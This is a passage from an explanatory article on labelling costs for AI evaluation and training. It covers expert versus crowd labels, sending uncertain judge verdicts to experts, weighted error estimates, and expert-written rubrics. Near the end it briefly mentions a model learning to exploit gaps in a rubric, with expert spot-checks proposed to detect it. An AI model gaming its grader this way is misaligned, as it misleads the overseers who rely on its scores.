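Dorner and colleagues note that the theorem also covers cheap human labels. If crowd workers are less accurate at judging a model's answers than the model is at producing them, their labels can't replace more than half of the expert labels either. Paying $16 an hour instead of $180 may save little, because the developer still needs nearly as many expert labels to correct the cheap ones.

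### Sending people only some of the items

Checking a random sample is an inefficient way to repair labels before training, because people spend most of their time confirming verdicts that were already right. A developer can instead send them the items the judge is least certain about, much as DeepSeek sent experts some of the proofs its automatic labeling couldn't settle.

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 answers and gets 1,000 wrong. The least certain fifth of its verdicts contains 600 of those errors, and experts are right 95% of the time. The options, at $16 per expert label, are:

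| Items that experts label | Cost | Wrong labels that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1,000 |
| A random 2,000 | $32,000 | 900 |
| The 2,000 least certain | $32,000 | 500 |
| All 10,000 | $160,000 | 500 |

In this example, having experts label only the selected items gives labels as accurate as having them label everything, at a fifth of the price. This result assumes that the judge's uncertainty indicates where it is wrong and that the experts remain accurate on the items the judge found difficult. If they were right on only 85% of those items, 700 wrong labels would remain. In either case, the judge's 400 confident errors remain, and training may reinforce any that are consistent.

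Selection causes a different problem in measurement. In a method by Jung and colleagues (2024), a judge abstains when its confidence is low. Dorner and colleagues warn that this can distort an evaluation if the judge abstains more often on answers of a certain quality. For example, removing the hard items would make a model look better than it is.

A developer can avoid this by sampling from every group and weighting each group's error rate by its share of all verdicts. Suppose experts check 140 of the 2,000 least certain verdicts and find 42 wrong (30%), then check 60 of the other 8,000 and find three wrong (5%). The unweighted error rate in this sample is 22.5%, but the least certain verdicts make up only a fifth of the total. The weighted estimate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%, or 10%.

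*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of sampling with limits on the judge's two error rates. The method divides the answers into equal groups by the judge's confidence and can assign more human labels to the uncertain groups. Within each group, the human labels also set a plausible range for the error rates, and the method rules out estimates that would need rates outside that range. This matters most when labels are scarce, because a few unusual items could otherwise produce an absurd error rate.

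In their tests, the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate was up to about 30% lower than with the best competing method. Without the groups, the improvement was at most about 9%. The method's estimates are somewhat biased but more stable, so Dorner and colleagues' theorem, which covers only unbiased estimates, doesn't apply. If the plausible range is wrong, the estimate will be too. A 30% reduction is roughly what a developer would get from 40% more labels, which is useful but doesn't come close to removing the need for people.

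### Paying for automatic checks instead

One objection to human labels is that each label grades only one answer, while an automatic check can grade any number. AI companies have largely acted on this view. According to the feature article about Katya, models improved at programming because a computer could test their code, and companies then spent billions of dollars having professionals write grading criteria for other kinds of work.

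Writing a rubric costs less than grading by hand when a prompt will get many answers. Suppose a lawyer spends three hours writing an ideal answer and a rubric for one prompt, at a cost of $285. Grading a single answer by hand takes ten minutes and costs $16, so the rubric recovers its cost after 18 answers. If training generates 160 answers to the prompt, the lawyer's work costs $1.78 per answer, plus a few cents for the model that applies the rubric. Paying someone to write tests for code is even easier to justify, because a program can run them.

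This is an argument against having people grade every answer, which hardly anyone proposes. Rubrics still rely on human judgment, because the lawyer decides what a good answer contains. The saving also depends on the rubric still working as the model learns to exploit its gaps. Rubrics for 1,000 prompts would cost $285,000. Having experts grade 200 recent answers at 20 points during training would add $63,000, or 22%, and would give the developer a chance to notice when high scores stopped indicating good answers.

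No automatic check is possible at any price for a question on which experts reasonably disagree, such as whether a patient who feels well should stop an antidepressant. If 300 of the 1,000 prompts contained such a question, a panel of five at $300 per item would cost $90,000. That is less than a third of the cost of the rubrics, so the developer could afford both.
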